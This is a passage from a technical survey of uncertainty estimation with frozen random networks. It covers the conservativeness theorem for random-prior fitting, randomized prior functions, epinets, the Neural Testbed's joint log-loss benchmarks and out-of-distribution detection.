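| CIFAR-10 photographs | LSUN scenes | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |

The ensembles without starting functions still detected many foreign images, even though the infinite-width limit predicts no disagreement. Using only a frozen network improved results on the digits but worsened them on the photographs, where its score for house numbers was worse than chance. At these widths, the rule that a frozen network leaves the ordering of inputs unchanged therefore holds only approximately. Increasing the prior scale in a finite network should shift the ordering towards the one the frozen function produces, because the label-dependent part of the variance doesn't grow with that scale.

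#### Cross-entropy loss

The formulas for $f_\infty$ require squared error, whose training signal is linear in the output. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, where the signal is the difference between the softmax probabilities and the label. This difference isn't linear in the output, so outputs that are normally distributed at initialization are no longer normally distributed after training. If the network can separate the training data perfectly, the scores also keep growing instead of converging. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation to the network remained accurate across loss functions, but this doesn't give a closed form for the variance.

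He and colleagues avoid the problem by treating classification as regression. Each class has its own output, and the label is a large number for the correct class and zero for the others. They then rescale the outputs on held-out data to obtain probabilities. The size of the large number matters because $\delta$ can't adapt to the labels. They found that larger values tended to give more confident predictions, and that the choice could trade performance on familiar data against performance on unfamiliar data.

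#### Early stopping

The theorems about trained variances assume convergence, but some of the conclusions survive if training stops early. After time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the equations that Zanger and colleagues solve on the way to their result give the same expressions with $A(x)$ replaced by

$$A_t(x) = A(x)\,\big(I - e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\big).$$

Because the variance is still linear in the starting kernel, the ensemble with $\delta$ is still at least as uncertain as a plain one stopped at the same time, and a frozen network of the same architecture still multiplies the variance by $1+\beta^2$. The expected RND error is still twice the plain-ensemble variance if both train for the same time.

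Stopping training early breaks the exact match with a noiseless posterior. If training stops after correcting half of the initial error at the single training input, the ensemble with $\delta$ has a variance of 0.5 there instead of 0, and 1.67 instead of 1.56 at 60 degrees. In this idealized setting, stopping early can only raise the variance above the posterior's, but this is not guaranteed for a finite network stopped by a validation score.

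#### Optimizers and changing data

The equations also describe gradient descent on the whole dataset with very small steps. Practical training uses small random batches and often an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which changes the effective kernel by rescaling the step for each weight. Zanger and colleagues add that their dataset is fixed, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's data change as it explores. The equivalence has therefore not yet been shown for exploration, RND's best-known use.

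## The conservativeness theorem for random-prior fitting

The exact formulas for wide networks assume infinite width, squared error and very small gradient steps. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020), Ciosek and colleagues prove a looser result that assumes almost nothing about training. They show that the expected imitation error is never smaller than the posterior variance of a hypothetical Bayesian method whose prior is the distribution of the frozen networks. They also prove concentration, meaning that the uncertainty estimate goes to zero as data accumulate.

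### The identity behind the theorem

Take a frozen network $f$ with one output. Write $F = f(X)$ for its outputs on the training inputs and $h_F$ for the predictor after training on them. Now imagine a statistician who knows how the frozen weights are distributed and sees $F$, but doesn't see the weights. Bayes' rule gives this person a posterior mean $\mu_F(x)$ and a posterior variance $v_F(x)$ for the value of $f$ at a new input $x$. The predictor is another guess based on the same information, and its error splits into two parts:

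$$f(x) - h_F(x) = \big[f(x) - \mu_F(x)\big] + \big[\mu_F(x) - h_F(x)\big].$$

Square both sides and average over all the frozen networks that could have produced the same $F$. The square of the first bracket averages to $v_F(x)$, by definition. The second bracket is the same for all these networks, because the predictor has seen only $F$. The cross term is twice the second bracket times the average of the first, and that average is zero because $\mu_F(x)$ is the mean of $f(x)$ given $F$. Averaging over $F$ as well gives

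$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h_F(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[v_F(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_F(x)-h_F(x))^2\big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the expected imitation error is at least the average posterior variance. The predictor may have its own randomness, such as its starting weights or the order of its training batches. The same steps work with that randomness held fixed, as long as it is independent of the frozen network.

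The proof doesn't depend on gradient descent, convergence or the predictor's architecture. Even an untrained predictor satisfies the inequality, though the last term is then large. On average, poor optimization can therefore make the estimate too high but not too low.

The one-hidden-layer example from the infinite-width analysis has one training input and a new input 60 degrees away from it. The frozen network's outputs at the two inputs have a covariance of 0.609, so the posterior mean is $0.609F$ and the posterior variance is 0.629. The table compares several predictors on this example.

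| Predictor | Prediction at the new input | Squared gap to the posterior mean | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | $0.609F$ | 0 | 0.629 |
| Infinitely wide network, starting function subtracted | $0.471F$ | 0.019 | 0.648 |
| Repeats the nearest training output | $F$ | 0.153 | 0.782 |
| Always predicts zero | $0$ | 0.371 | 1.000 |
| Infinitely wide network, ordinary random start | $0.471F$ plus the remains of its starting function | 0.667 | 1.296 |

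An ordinary wide network has a larger expected error here than a predictor that always outputs zero, because its random initialization adds to the error.

### Average labels and actual labels

The identity concerns the posterior variance averaged over $F$, the outputs of random networks. A developer wants the posterior variance for the task's actual labels, which did not come from a random network. Ciosek and colleagues give an amortized version of the theorem, which applies to this average, and a strict version, which does not average over $F$.

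The amortized version holds for any prior with finite second moments and exchangeable outputs. Finite second moments ensure that the variances exist. Exchangeable outputs have the same joint distribution in any order, so each output has the same expected error, and the average error over $M$ outputs estimates it.

This version can still understate the uncertainty for a particular dataset. Suppose the prior picks a scale of 1 or 10 with equal probability, then draws a function from a Gaussian process with variance 1 and multiplies it by that scale. Consider an input whose covariance with the training inputs is zero. A perfect predictor outputs zero there, and its expected squared error is the average of 1 and 100, which is 50.5. If the labels are large enough to show that the scale is 10, the posterior variance is 100, about twice the estimate, whereas if they show that the scale is 1, the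 estimate is about 50 times too high.

The strict version assumes that the prior is a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process's posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels, so $v_F(x)$ is the same number $v(x)$ for every $F$. The bound then holds for any set of labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h_F(x))^2\big] \ge v(x).$$

#### How wide the frozen network must be

A real frozen network has finite width, so it is only approximately a Gaussian process. In the example network with $n$ hidden units, the output is exactly Gaussian once the hidden weights are fixed, but its variance depends on those weights. For an input of length 1, this variance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/n}$, which is 32% for 50 units and 10% for 500. The frozen network therefore behaves like a mild form of the two-scale prior, since its outputs at the training inputs give some information about its variance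 elsewhere. The strict theorem then holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as the frozen network gets wider, regardless of the predictor's width.

When the network has several outputs, the identity conditions on all of them at the training inputs. The outputs of a finite network share hidden layers, so observing many of them narrows the posterior for each one. A task with a single label per input gives less information, so its posterior variance is larger on average. This difference also disappears in the infinite-width limit, where the outputs are independent.

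#### Label noise

If the task's labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the developer needs to add matching noise to the frozen outputs, once, before training the predictor on them. The statistician in the proof then sees noisy values, and the bound becomes the posterior variance for noisy labels. If the error is also measured against a noisy output at the new input, it includes an extra $\sigma^2$, which the estimator can subtract.

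Without the added noise, the bound is the posterior variance for noiseless labels, which is smaller than the one for noisy labels. Take the earlier Gaussian process example, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and one training point. The posterior variance at that point is about 0.01, but a predictor that fits the clean frozen outputs exactly has zero error there. At an input whose covariance with the training point is 0.5, the best possible predictor has an expected error of 0.75. Subtracting the noise variance gives 0.74, slightly less than the posterior variance of 0.752.

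### Can the predictor copy the frozen network?

Burda and colleagues' digit experiment suggested that gradient descent doesn't usually find a predictor that copies the frozen network everywhere. The identity gives a theoretical reason for this. A predictor that learns about the frozen network only from its outputs on the training data can't, on average, do better than the posterior mean.

That condition is easy to violate by accident. If the target and the predictor share an architecture and a random seed, they start with the same weights. The error is then zero at every input, so the gradient is also zero and training changes nothing. The proof fails at the cross term because the second bracket now depends on more than $F$. Starting the predictor from a copy of the target's early layers also breaks the condition. Choosing when to stop training by checking the imitation error on held-out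 inputs is less serious. The predictor then depends on the target's outputs at those inputs, so they count as part of $X$.

A predictor could also recover the frozen function from that function's outputs on the training data. A frozen network with 10,000 weights and 100 outputs produces 5 million numbers on 50,000 training inputs, which could in principle determine the whole function. The theorem would still hold, but the posterior variance under this finite prior would be close to zero, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The Gaussian process assumption excludes this case, since no finite set of outputs determines an infinitely wide random network everywhere.

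Gradient descent probably can't recover the weights of a moderately large network this way, and its failure would add error to the gap term. But for a finite frozen network, the claim that the error stays above the Gaussian process's posterior variance is supported by experiments like the one with digits, not by the theorem.

### From the expectation to a few random networks

The theorem averages over random frozen networks, while a developer usually trains a few or only one. At infinite width, the scaled chi-squared law gives the chances that the average squared error of several independent outputs is too low:

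| Independent outputs | Below the expected error | Below half of it | Below a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 61% | 32% | 4% |
| 10 | 56% | 11% | 0.02% |

For one output, the last figure is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$ of zero. An estimate that is conservative in expectation can therefore be too low in most draws. If the predictor equals the posterior mean, a single output underestimates the posterior variance in 68% of draws. The ordinary wide network from the first table underestimates it less often, because its expected error is about twice the posterior variance. At 60 degrees, its estimate falls below the posterior variance in about 51% of draws with one output and 10% with ten.

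Outputs that share hidden layers are less informative than independent ones. In the example network with 50 hidden units, before any training, the average of 512 squared outputs of the frozen network varies by about 32% from one random network to the next, roughly as much as an average of 19 squared independent outputs would. With 512 hidden units it varies by about 12%, equivalent to about 146 independent outputs. Averaging over several frozen networks can remove this variation, but adding outputs to one network can't.

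#### Checking the finite-sample bound

Ciosek and colleagues extend the guarantee to a finite number of frozen networks in Corollary 1, by adding a correction to the average error. Chebyshev's inequality shows what form the correction must take. Let $\bar e$ be the average error over $B$ independent frozen networks, $m$ its expected value and $\tau^2$ the variance of the error from one network. Then

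$$P\big(|\bar e - m| \ge t\big) \le \frac{\tau^2}{B\,t^2}.$$

Setting $t = \tau/\sqrt{B\delta}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\bar e + \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{B\,\delta}} \;\ge\; m \;\ge\; v(x).$$

The corollary's correction term is the standard deviation of $\bar e$ divided by $\sqrt\delta$. Using the variance instead would make the corollary invalid, because the variance has the wrong units. Suppose there are ten frozen networks with one output each, the outputs are in metres, the expected error is 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$. The correct term is 0.02, twice the expected error. Using the variance gives about 0.00009, less than 1% of the expected error. If the developer switches to centimetres, the expected error becomes 100 and the correct term 200, still twice as large. The term with the variance becomes about 8,900, or 89 times the expected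 error.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so the correction can be large. If the errors are normal and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 28% of the expected error even with 512 independent outputs in total.

In practice the developer doesn't know $\tau$ and estimates it from the spread of the $B$ errors. The guarantee then no longer follows from Chebyshev's inequality alone. If every error is small by chance, their spread is probably small too, so the correction shrinks when it is most needed. A single frozen network has no spread across networks from which to estimate $\tau$.

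The bound applies only to a single input chosen without reference to the frozen network. An optimizer that searches for inputs with low uncertainty will tend to find places where the predictor and target agree by chance. To cover 100 candidate inputs at once with this bound, the developer has to divide $\delta$ by 100, which makes the correction ten times larger.

### Conservative relative to which posterior?

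The theorem compares the uncertainty estimate with the posterior under the frozen network's own prior, not with the error of the network that performs the task.

An uncertainty estimate can satisfy the theorem and still miss a large error on the task. Let each frozen function be $f(x) = a + bx$, with random $a$ and $b$, and train a linear predictor on its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Two points determine a line, so the predictor matches the frozen function everywhere and the imitation error is zero even at $x = 100$. The posterior variance is also zero there, so the estimate is conservative, as the theorem guarantees. Now suppose the true relationship in the task is $y = x^2$. The labels at the two training points are 0 and 1, so a linear task network predicts 100 at $x = 100$ with zero estimated uncertainty, but the correct value is 10,000.

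The theorem also does not help in choosing the scale of the frozen network's outputs. Rescaling them changes both the posterior variance and the imitation error, so the inequality holds at every scale.

A predictor can be conservative under one prior and overconfident under another. In the 60-degree example, the expected error of ordinary RND at infinite width is 1.296, which is more than the posterior variance of 0.629 under the NNGP prior but less than the posterior variance of 1.556 under a prior whose kernel is the NTK. With the modified target of Zanger and colleagues, the expected error equals the posterior variance under the NTK prior.

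Their construction also relaxes the width requirement in the strict theorem. Once the predictor's starting weights are fixed, the modified target is exactly Gaussian at any width, so the identity gives a bound at finite width. This bound comes from combining the two papers, not from either one. Its prior is that of the target alone and varies with the predictor's starting weights.

The theorem may also not account for the useful part of the signal. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting a constant zero was enough to produce an exploration bonus. A target that is always zero has no prior variance, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least zero. But in the infinite-width example, the expected error at 60 degrees with this target is 0.648, all of it from the predictor's random initialization.

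### Does the theorem apply to ensembles?

Ciosek and colleagues prove their theorem for imitation error, so it doesn't directly cover randomized prior functions and epinets, which measure uncertainty by how much predictions vary. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022), which adds frozen networks to ensembles of networks that map one function to another, makes broader claims. It cites theoretical results as showing that the uncertainty from randomized prior networks is conservative and reliably detects out-of-distribution samples. A lower bound on imitation error doesn't establish either claim. Reliable detection also requires the estimate to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

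#### Randomized prior functions

A similar lower bound for randomized prior functions does follow from the same conditioning step. What follows is a derivation, not a theorem quoted from the paper. Write a member's output as $g(x) = f_k(x) + \alpha\,p(x)$, with $p$ frozen. During training, $f_k$ receives information about $p$ only through $p(X)$. Hold $p(X)$ fixed, along with the member's own starting weights and any other training randomness. The trainable part's output at $x$ is then fixed, while $p(x)$ still has its posterior variance. By the law of total variance,

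$$\mathrm{Var}[g(x)] \ge \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_F(x)\big], \qquad F = p(X).$$

If the frozen network is close to a Gaussian process, the right-hand side is $\alpha^2 v(x)$, the posterior variance for noiseless labels under the scaled prior. The derivation holds with weight decay, early stopping, learned features and any loss function. It also holds when all the labels are zero, the case in which the members of a plain ensemble can end up making the same predictions.

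The theorem has limits similar to those of imitation error. The bound applies to the variance across infinitely many members, and the variance across five can fall well below it. The bound is not useful where the frozen function can be predicted from its outputs at the training inputs. In reinforcement learning, the training targets also contain the frozen network's values at the next states, so those states count as training inputs.

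#### Epinets

In an epinet, the frozen term $\alpha\sum_i p^i(x)z_i$ at a new input $x$ still varies with the frozen weights when the random index $z$ and the outputs of the $D_Z$ frozen networks on the training inputs are fixed. If the frozen networks are independent and each has posterior variance $v(x)$, then the variance of the score over $z$, averaged over random draws of the frozen networks, is at least $\alpha^2 D_Z\,v(x)$.

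This bound is weaker in practice because an epinet has only one frozen part, with no averaging over the choice of that part. The frozen networks can also be tiny, and therefore far from a Gaussian process. If they receive the base network's features instead of the raw input, the bound does not protect against feature collapse.

#### Plain ensembles

An infinitely wide plain ensemble trained without weight decay satisfies the inequality for the NNGP prior, as He and colleagues showed. A derivation from the identity also gives the size of the gap. The random part of a trained member's prediction is what remains of its starting function $f_0$:

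$$f_0(x) - A(x)\,f_0(X),$$

where $A(x)$ is the row of weights that the NTK determines. The function $f_0$ takes the place of the frozen network, and $A(x)f_0(X)$ takes the place of the predictor, since it depends only on $f_0$ at the training inputs. Writing $C(x) = \mathcal{K}(x,X)\,\mathcal{K}(X,X)^{-1}$ for the weights of the posterior mean, the identity becomes

$$v_{\mathcal{K}}(x) = v_{\text{post}}(x) + \big[A(x)-C(x)\big]\,\mathcal{K}(X,X)\,\big[A(x)-C(x)\big]^\top.$$

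The left side is the plain ensemble's variance, and $v_{\text{post}}$ is the posterior variance under the NNGP prior. The last term is never negative. At 60 degrees, the equation is $0.648 = 0.629 + 0.019$.

In this limit, random-prior fitting and a plain ensemble both satisfy the inequality for the same prior, so conservativeness doesn't distinguish them. Outside this limit, training a finite plain ensemble changes the same weights that produce its starting function, so the result can depend on more than $f_0(X)$. The lower bound for randomized prior functions still applies there, with or without weight decay.

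### Concentration

A conservative estimate can still be useless. A developer who reported the prior variance $k(x,x)$ at every input would never underestimate the posterior variance, but the estimate would be as high on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones. Ciosek and colleagues therefore also prove that the uncertainty estimate goes to zero as the training set grows, under three main assumptions:

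- The training error vanishes, even for very large training sets. With noisy targets, this means the error left after subtracting the noise variance.
- The predictors are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed constant $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.
- The test points come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

A simplified argument shows why these assumptions are enough in a bounded input space without noise. Suppose the frozen network also has Lipschitz constant $L$, and let $x_i$ be the training input nearest to the test point $x$, at distance $d$. Then

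$$|f(x)-h(x)| \le |f(x_i)-h(x_i)| + 2Ld.$$

The first term on the right shrinks as the training error vanishes. The second shrinks as the sample grows, because training points drawn from the same distribution as the test points fill in the regions where test points appear. If $L = 1$, $d = 0.1$ and the predictor fits $x_i$ exactly, the squared error at $x$ is at most 0.04.

By this argument, the convergence may be very slow. Halving the typical distance to the nearest training input takes about 8 times as much data in three dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty. Real images have many more dimensions, though they may occupy a much smaller region of the input space. The theorem doesn't predict how large the estimate will be on a dataset of a given size.

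The Lipschitz assumption also requires one constant that holds for every dataset size. Any single network of the usual kind has some Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, but if the predictor becomes steeper as it fits more points, $2Ld$ need not shrink. The training error also does not vanish if the predictor is too small to fit the target or optimization stalls. In both cases the estimate stays conservative but may remain high on familiar inputs.

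The concentration result does not cover test points from a different distribution than the training data. This is compatible with the method's purpose, since uncertainty should remain high at those points, but only the lower bound offers any guarantee that it does. For an exploring agent, the assumption of a shared distribution holds only in part, because the distribution of new states shifts with the agent's behaviour. The uncertainty estimate therefore need not concentrate until that behaviour settles.

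## Tests on synthetic data with a known answer

The proofs don't show how well finite networks with ordinary training on class labels approximate a Bayesian posterior. Synthetic data can help answer this because the researcher chooses the random process that generates the labels, and so knows the true probability of every label at every input. Exact Bayesian inference under that process would get the best possible average score. When random neural networks generate the labels, exact inference takes too much computation, but a lower loss still means a better approximation. The process also supplies unlimited new test data, so methods can't slowly overfit to one test set.

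### Scoring several labels together

Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the label that occurred. Marginal log-loss scores one label at a time, while joint log-loss applies the same formula to the probability the model assigned to several labels together.

The two models of the rabbit-or-duck drawing, one treating it as ambiguous and the other as unfamiliar, show the difference:

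| Labels from two people | Ambiguous | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both models give even odds for a single label, so both have a marginal log-loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If everyone sees a rabbit, the first model's joint log-loss is 1.39 for two labels and 6.93 for ten, while the second's is 0.69 in both cases. If people disagree, the second model's loss becomes infinite once two labels differ, because it gave that outcome zero probability. The joint log-loss therefore penalizes a model for overstating epistemic uncertainty as well as for understating it.

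Tests with a known answer usually subtract the log-loss of the true probabilities from each method's log-loss, which doesn't change the ranking of the methods. Even the exact posterior has a positive loss on this scale, because the training data don't fully determine which function generated the labels.

#### Joint predictions and decisions

In the epinet paper, Osband and colleagues give two theorems about decisions, which they state informally as follows:

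- There is a decision problem in which a model with a small expected marginal log-loss leads to actions no better than random guessing.
- In any decision problem, a model with a small expected joint log-loss leads to near-optimal expected reward.

A case with two labels shows why the first is true. Suppose the labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are always equal, and are both $+1$ or both $-1$ with even odds. The action is a pair of signs $(a_1, a_2)$, and the reward is

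$$1 - \left(\frac{a_1y_1 + a_2y_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The reward is always 1 for opposite signs and 0 for equal signs. A model that treats the labels as independent predicts an average reward of 0.5 for every action, so an agent using it chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. With ten labels, random guesses in the same construction earn 0.9 out of a possible 1, so the loss from ignoring dependence can be small.

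For the second theorem, let $D$ be the model's expected joint log-loss minus that of the exact posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. This bound is 0.1 when $D$ is 0.005, but it reaches 1 when $D$ is 0.5 and is then uninformative, because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, turn this scoring rule into an open-source benchmark. Each test problem works as follows:

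1. Draw a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which serves as the true function.
2. Draw two-dimensional training inputs from a standard normal distribution, and draw one of two labels for each input using the true network's probabilities.
3. Train the method under test on these examples.
4. Draw new inputs from the same normal distribution and score the predictions for one label and for ten labels together.

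The benchmark covers seven training-set sizes, from 1 to 1,000 examples, and three levels of label noise. The noise level depends on a temperature that divides the true network's outputs before the softmax. At 0.01 the labels are almost deterministic, and at 0.5 they are noisy.

The sweep for ensembles covered 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members and a range of weight penalties. For ensembles with prior functions, it also covered three bootstrap options, including none, and kept the prior scale at 3 divided by the square root of the temperature. Plain ensembles gained little beyond ten members. For each method, the settings reported below gave the lowest sum of the one-label loss and a tenth of the ten-label loss.

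| Method | Accuracy | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout, which switches off random units | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel, which turns a random index into network weights | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
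| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling, which adds noise to training to sample the posterior | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ten-label loss distinguishes these methods, while accuracy and the one-label loss barely do. Langevin sampling should approach the exact posterior with enough computation, so its score is a useful reference. The plain ensemble closes about 3% of the gap in this loss between a single network and Langevin sampling, and the ensemble with prior functions closes about 84%.

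If Langevin sampling matched the exact posterior, the second theorem's bound would be 0.90 for the plain ensemble and 0.37 for the ensemble with prior functions. The guarantee about decisions is therefore loose even for the better ensemble.

The benefit of prior functions depends on the amount of data. At the middle noise level, ensembles with and without prior functions had similar one-label losses, but prior functions greatly improved the ten-label loss when data were scarce. In two dimensions, they helped only with 30 or fewer training points. The advantage also grew with the number of labels scored together.

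#### The priors match the true functions

The frozen functions in these ensembles came from the same distribution as the true functions. This favours prior functions, because each member starts with a correct description of what the truth might look like, which a developer working on a real task doesn't have. The result shows that training can turn a correct prior into a fairly good approximation of the posterior, but not how the method behaves with a wrong one.

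In another experiment, Osband and colleagues kept the tuned settings but changed the process that generates the data, using seven activation functions and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores were highly correlated across these processes, while their marginal scores could be negatively correlated. This is a mild test of misspecification, since every true function was still a random network. The high correlation also doesn't show that prior functions kept an advantage of the same size.

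#### Choosing actions

The same random networks can generate bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. In one version, the agent chose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, over 50,000 steps. At each step, it drew one function from its approximate posterior and took the action for which that function predicted the highest reward.

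The total reward a method lost correlated strongly with its ten-label loss on the two-dimensional testbed, but not significantly with its one-label loss. This supports the link between joint prediction and decisions in practice, though the actions also came from a standard normal distribution. Langevin sampling was too slow to include.

### Testing in higher dimensions

Scoring predictions for ten random inputs together becomes uninformative when there are many possible inputs. Suppose there are a million coins, each with its own unknown bias, and each of ten flips uses a coin chosen at random. The chance of flipping any coin twice is about 0.0045%, so a model that wrongly treats repeated flips of the same coin as independent gets an almost perfect score.

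Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, found the same problem in logistic regression. With ten input dimensions, even when 10,000 inputs were scored together, the optimal model's loss was still more than half that of a model that always gave even odds. They proposed dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs and fills a batch of ten by picking from those two at random. The repeated inputs make the dependence between labels visible.

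If the test repeats a single input, a model that ignores its input and assumes one shared, unknown bias for all coins gets the best possible score. Dyadic sampling, which uses two inputs, exposes that mistake, but Osband and colleagues call it a heuristic and say that a model could do well on it and badly on many distinct inputs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses dyadic sampling to score predicted preferences.

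With dyadic sampling, the advantage of prior functions reappeared in 100 dimensions. Prior functions also helped with larger training sets as the input dimension grew, so "little data" can mean many more examples in a high-dimensional problem.

Osband and colleagues then compared the testbed with ten real datasets, mostly of small images. The methods' joint scores on the testbed and on the real data correlated at 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Real labels don't come from random networks, so this result partly addresses the concern about matched priors. However, the correlation is based on seven methods, each tuned separately for the testbed and for the real data.

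### When prior functions and bootstrapping help

The testbed's ensembles with prior functions could also use the bootstrap, so their results don't separate the effects of the two. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) compared plain ensembles, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and the bootstrap. They found that the bootstrap matters most when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs.

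The linear example with two weights shows why a prior function alone can't always reproduce the exact posterior. With clean labels, the ensemble with frozen functions had variances of 0.04 and 1, while the exact posterior had 0.2 and 1. Multiplying the variance of the frozen functions by 5, with the penalty unchanged, gives 0.2 and 5. This corrects the uncertainty in the direction with data but makes it five times too large in the direction without data.

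Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Let $\gamma_i$ be the expected signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$, $\bar\gamma$ the average of these ratios, and $T$ the number of training examples. If an ensemble uses prior functions without perturbed labels and its average equals the posterior mean, its expected divergence from the posterior is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}.$$

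With two directions whose ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.79 at 100 examples and approaches 0.83 as the number of examples grows, so more data doesn't remove the error. Adding label noise of the right size removes it if the other settings also match the prior and the noise.

The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal. For standard normal inputs with constant noise, a large enough prior scale nearly reproduces the posterior, but the variance of the frozen functions must be $1 + T\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$ times the true prior variance. With 100 examples and a noise variance a quarter of the prior variance, this factor is 401. The prior scale that scores best can therefore be far larger than the scale of the true function, because it also compensates for the missing label noise.

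Their experiments with neural networks and bandits gave similar results. The table describes joint predictions, except in the bandit row, which describes lost reward.

| Test | Adding prior functions to a plain ensemble | Adding the bootstrap as well |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed with 100 dimensions, settings tuned for each problem | Large improvement | No further improvement |
| Testbed with a quarter of one class mislabelled | Large improvement | Further improvement |
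| CIFAR-10 photographs, from 10 to 50,000 training images | Large improvement, greatest with few images | No further improvement |
| CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the images in five classes mislabelled | Almost none | Improvement when members skip 10% or 25% of examples |
| Linear bandit whose noise varies between actions | Large improvement | Further improvement |

The bootstrap also helped on the ordinary testbed when the same settings had to be used for every problem, which makes it useful to a developer who can't tune for each task. On the ten-dimensional mislabelled testbed, it helped mainly at intermediate training sizes. With very little data the prior dominates, and with a lot of data there is little uncertainty left.

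Prior functions usually help, but the mislabelled photographs are an exception. With the best prior scale from a sweep between 0 and 10, an ensemble with prior functions performed almost the same as a plain ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that their small random convolutional networks may have been ineffective in that setting. Such networks may not resemble the true function for photographs, so the result may reflect a poor prior.

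Within roughly the right range, the prior scale did not affect performance on the testbed very much. With 100 dimensions, little noise and small training sets, the plain ensemble scored close to a model that gives each of the two classes a probability of one half, but ensembles with a suitable prior scale did better.

### The epinet on the testbed

Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on the extended testbed, with 2, 10 or 100 input dimensions and between 1 and 1,000 training examples per dimension. Its joint predictions were much better than those of a plain ensemble of 100 networks, and its marginal predictions were about the same. They report that the results remain compelling against ensembles with prior functions, which are a fairer comparison because both methods contain frozen networks.

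Based on the published layer sizes, the base network and epinet together have about 1.7 times as many weights as one ensemble member with 2 inputs, and about 1.9 times as many with 100. A 100-member ensemble is therefore more than 50 times as large as the base network and epinet combined, though the epinet needs many passes through its small module for each prediction.

The epinet's tiny frozen networks were random, but they weren't exact draws from the process that generated the data. Widening them improved performance up to a point. This may be because wider networks resemble the true function more closely, but the extra width could help for other reasons.

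### From joint predictions to uncertainty far from the data

A good joint score on the testbed doesn't show that uncertainty is high far from the data, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In two dimensions, about 1.1% of them lie more than 3 units from the centre, and about four in a million lie more than 5 units away. The original testbed uses 100,000 inputs to compute the ten-label loss in each setting, and usually none of them lie beyond 5 units.

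The score does not reliably measure distant uncertainty, as two hypothetical models show. A model that matched the exact posterior within 5 units of the centre but gave one class a probability of 99% everywhere beyond that would score almost perfectly, despite being overconfident far away. An ordinary single network with large random disagreement added only beyond 5 units would have high distant uncertainty but score no better than the original network.

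The testbed does provide evidence about gaps within the training distribution. With three training points, many test inputs have no training data nearby, and prior functions help most when data are this scarce. In 100 dimensions, two independent inputs are typically about 14 units apart, so a test input is rarely close to any training input. Good joint predictions in these settings suggest that the ensemble members disagree where data are missing.

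Extending that evidence to other inputs requires trusting the prior. Suppose the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process with variance 1 and covariance $e^{-d^2/2}$ between inputs a distance $d$ apart. The developer's frozen functions vary more slowly, with covariance $e^{-d^2/18}$. After one noiseless training point, exact inference with this wrong prior gives a variance of 0.36 at a distance of 2, but the expected squared error there is 1.42. The correct prior would give a variance of 0.98. At a distance of 10, the wrong prior also gives a variance close to 1, so the overconfidence in this example occurs between the training point and the most distant inputs.

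A test can't reveal this failure if its frozen functions match the true process. A more direct test would keep the same training inputs, draw the test inputs from a wider distribution, and draw the frozen functions from a process clearly different from the true one.

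## Benchmarks against plain ensembles

Most supervised comparisons test uncertainty far from the training data by switching datasets. Researchers train a model on one set of images, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, then check whether its uncertainty rises on another, such as images of house numbers. Unlike most synthetic test inputs, these images come from a different real source, but nobody knows the correct posterior variance for them, so the benchmarks can only measure how well the uncertainty separates the two datasets or how often confident predictions are wrong.

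### Out-of-distribution detection and AUROC

An OOD detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

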